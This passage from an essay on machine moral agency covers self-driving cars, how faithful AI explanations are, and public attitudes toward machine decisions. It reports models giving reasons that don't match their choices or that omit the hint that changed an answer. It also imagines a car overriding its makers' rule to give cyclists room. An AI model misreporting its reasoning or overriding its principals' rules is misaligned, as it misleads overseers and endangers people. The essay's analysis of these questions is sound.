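Testers could ask a machine for reasons as well as choices. Takemoto did this with PaLM 2 in 2023 to find out why it had favoured less fit people and smaller groups. Its explanation was often that its choice would result in fewer deaths. But the two groups were the same size in the dilemmas about fitness, and in the others it had chosen to let the larger group die. Either the model had miscounted or the explanation was unrelated to the choice, and the words alone don't show which.

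Some driving models now produce written reasons too. In October 2025 researchers at the chip company Nvidia described Alpamayo-R1, which uses camera images to generate a short explanation of what the car should do and then plans a path. The explanation might be that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is about to cross. The researchers trained the model partly by rewarding it when its path agreed with its explanation, and reported that this improved the agreement by 37%. Nvidia announced a family of such models in January 2026.

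Agreement between a car's explanation and its path is useful, since a car that writes "slow down" and then accelerates is plainly faulty. But the path can agree with the explanation without depending on it. Alpamayo-R1's path planner also receives camera data, so it might slow the car because the vehicle ahead has braked, while the text mentions a pedestrian who happens to be standing nearby.

Engineers could use a simulator to test whether the car's explanation matches what caused its behavior. If they removed the pedestrian and the car slowed down just as much, she was probably not the reason. If they edited the explanation before the model planned its path and the path stayed the same, the explanation was probably not guiding it. They could also change something the explanation never mentions, such as the pedestrian's clothes. If the car then passed closer to people in shabby coats, the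 explanation would have left out a factor that affected its driving.

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, ran a test like this on language models in 2025. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so 39% of the time. Neither was a driving model, and both are now old, but the study shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what changed the answer.

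People also give unreliable explanations for their choices. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. An unreliable explanation therefore does not prove that a shopper or a machine has no reasons, but investigators should test a car's explanation of a crash before accepting it.

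### What people think about machines that decide

In nine studies published in 2018, Bigman and Gray found that participants mostly did not want machines to make moral decisions about driving, law, medicine or war. They disliked the idea even when the machine's decision turned out well.

Participants also believed that machines could neither fully think nor fully feel, and this belief statistically accounted for part of their aversion. In the last three studies, Bigman and Gray tried to make machines more acceptable by limiting them to giving advice, or by describing them as more capable of feeling or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to remove.

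People do blame machines, though. In 2015 Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues reported two online experiments with 316 people about a runaway train in a mine. The train would kill four miners unless someone switched it to a side track, where it would kill one. Some participants read that a repairman was at the switch, and others that a robot was. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more if it did nothing. They blamed the repairman more for throwing the switch than for leaving it alone, even though they generally thought he was allowed to throw it.

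These results are compatible with Bigman and Gray's. Someone may not want a robot at the switch but still think that a robot there should save the greater number. Not everyone finds it natural to judge a machine morally. In later surveys by Malle and colleagues about a military strike that might kill a child, 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI system, but only 51% were comfortable making them about an autonomous drone.

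All of this is evidence about people's attitudes. Companies need it to predict how the public will react to a crash, and courts may need it to understand why a jury blames a car. It is much weaker evidence about what moral agency requires. Malle and colleagues found in 2016 that people judged a humanlike robot more like a person than they did a mechanical-looking one. If such judgements determined whether a machine was a moral agent, a manufacturer could make its car a moral agent by making it look more human.

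Bigman and Gray's participants seem to agree with Véliz that feeling matters, but surveys can't establish whether they are right. The participants may be relying on a good moral insight, or on the fact that every moral agent they have met could feel. Attitudes count for more in theories like Strawson's, which explain responsibility through emotions such as resentment. But people can resent someone who did nothing wrong, so such a theory still needs an account of when resentment is appropriate.

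### Two cars that behave alike

Suppose engineers build two empty robotaxis that can recognise moral considerations, explain their choices and revise their principles as well as a thoughtful adult. The two cars would behave identically in every situation, but only one has conscious experiences, including pleasure and pain. In the morning a child runs into the road, and each car stops a metre short. In the afternoon each passes a cyclist too closely to save time and knocks him off his bicycle.

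The two cars would get the same score on every dilemma test. Whether they are alike in other ways depends partly on moral worth, the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing for the right reason. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because cheating would drive customers away. He acts rightly, but his honesty has no moral worth.

| | Only conscious beings can be moral agents | A moral agent need not be conscious | The designers decide and the car does not |
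|---|---|---|---|
| **Was it right to stop for the child?** | Yes, in both cases | Yes, in both cases | Yes, in both cases |
| **Did stopping have moral worth?** | Only the feeling car's stop could have it | Both cars' stops could have it | Neither car's did; any credit goes to people |
| **Whom can the cyclist blame?** | The feeling car, but not the unfeeling one; people in either case, if they were at fault | Either car, and people if they were at fault | Only people, in both cases |

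**Rightness.** The child is equally safe in front of either car, so on all three views each car did what it should have done. The answer can change when the car itself is at risk. If the feeling car steers into a wall to spare a pedestrian a sprained wrist, it may be badly hurt, and its pain counts toward the expected harm. It may have given up more than anyone could demand of it, whereas the unfeeling car has nothing of its own to lose. This difference arises because the feeling car is a moral patient, and someone who holds any of the three views can accept it.

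**Moral worth.** Those who accept the consciousness requirement say the feeling car could have stopped out of concern for the child, while the unfeeling one only did what such concern would have led it to do. They can leave open whether the feeling car's stop had moral worth, because Véliz and Sparrow think a moral agent needs more than experience. Semler would treat the two cars alike. In the podcast interview *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler 2026), she says that a zombie with all of a person's capacities except consciousness would be a moral agent.

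The view that designers decide gives the simplest answer for present cars, but it is harder to apply to these two cars. Johnson thinks a computer can't freely form an intention, and giving it the ability to feel pain would not obviously change that. Yet both cars can question and reject the crash policy they started with. If a car's makers told it to leave cyclists plenty of room and it later concluded that speed was more important, it is hard to maintain that the makers decided it should pass this cyclist closely. Someone who holds the view only because present cars can't question their policies could accept that these two cars decide for themselves. She would then have to say whether consciousness matters.

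Under every view, the cyclist can blame a company that ignored warnings about close passes. The views differ if the company did everything it reasonably could. Under the consciousness requirement, the unfeeling car may leave a responsibility gap that the feeling car would not. Semler can hold both cars responsible, though only the feeling one could be sorry. On the view that designers decide, neither car is to blame, and the makers of the feeling car must also justify creating something that can suffer on the road.

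A dilemma test therefore has a different use on each view. If moral agency requires consciousness, no test of behaviour alone can tell these two cars apart. If it doesn't, a test that examined more than agreement with a survey could provide evidence of moral agency. Semler suggests checking whether a system can pick out what matters morally in a situation and reason about it consistently, and looking inside it for the representations that some philosophers think beliefs consist of. If the designers make the ethical decisions, the test checks a product, as a crash test does, and a bad result is a reason to question the people who made it.

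### The points that remain in dispute

Some philosophers would reject the comparison of the two cars. If consciousness consists in the right kind of information processing, two cars with the same processing must either both be conscious or both not be. Cars that behave alike could still differ in consciousness if they processed information differently, so the comparison works only for such cars. Supporters of the Organic view would say that neither car could feel anything unless it was more like a living thing.

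Véliz and Semler would still disagree about whether a being that had never felt anything could understand why pain matters. A machine that explained perfectly why pain is bad would not settle this, because Semler could count the explanation as understanding and Véliz could call it a good imitation. More data about how an unfeeling car behaves would not settle whether a child's safety could matter to it either, since the two philosophers already agree about what the car does.

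The dispute over blame is partly about what the word "responsible" means. Bernáth and Semler could agree about how to treat a car after a crash and still disagree about whether it was responsible.

There is also no settled answer to how much control designers must lose before a decision counts as the car's own, and engineers may have to face this question before they build a car that feels. A car that adjusts its following distance after a near miss has not taken control of its crash policy. A car that could read accident reports, conclude that its makers had undervalued cyclists and change its own weights would more plausibly be making its own decisions. Many possible cars fall between these two, and none of the three views specifies exactly where a decision becomes the car's own.
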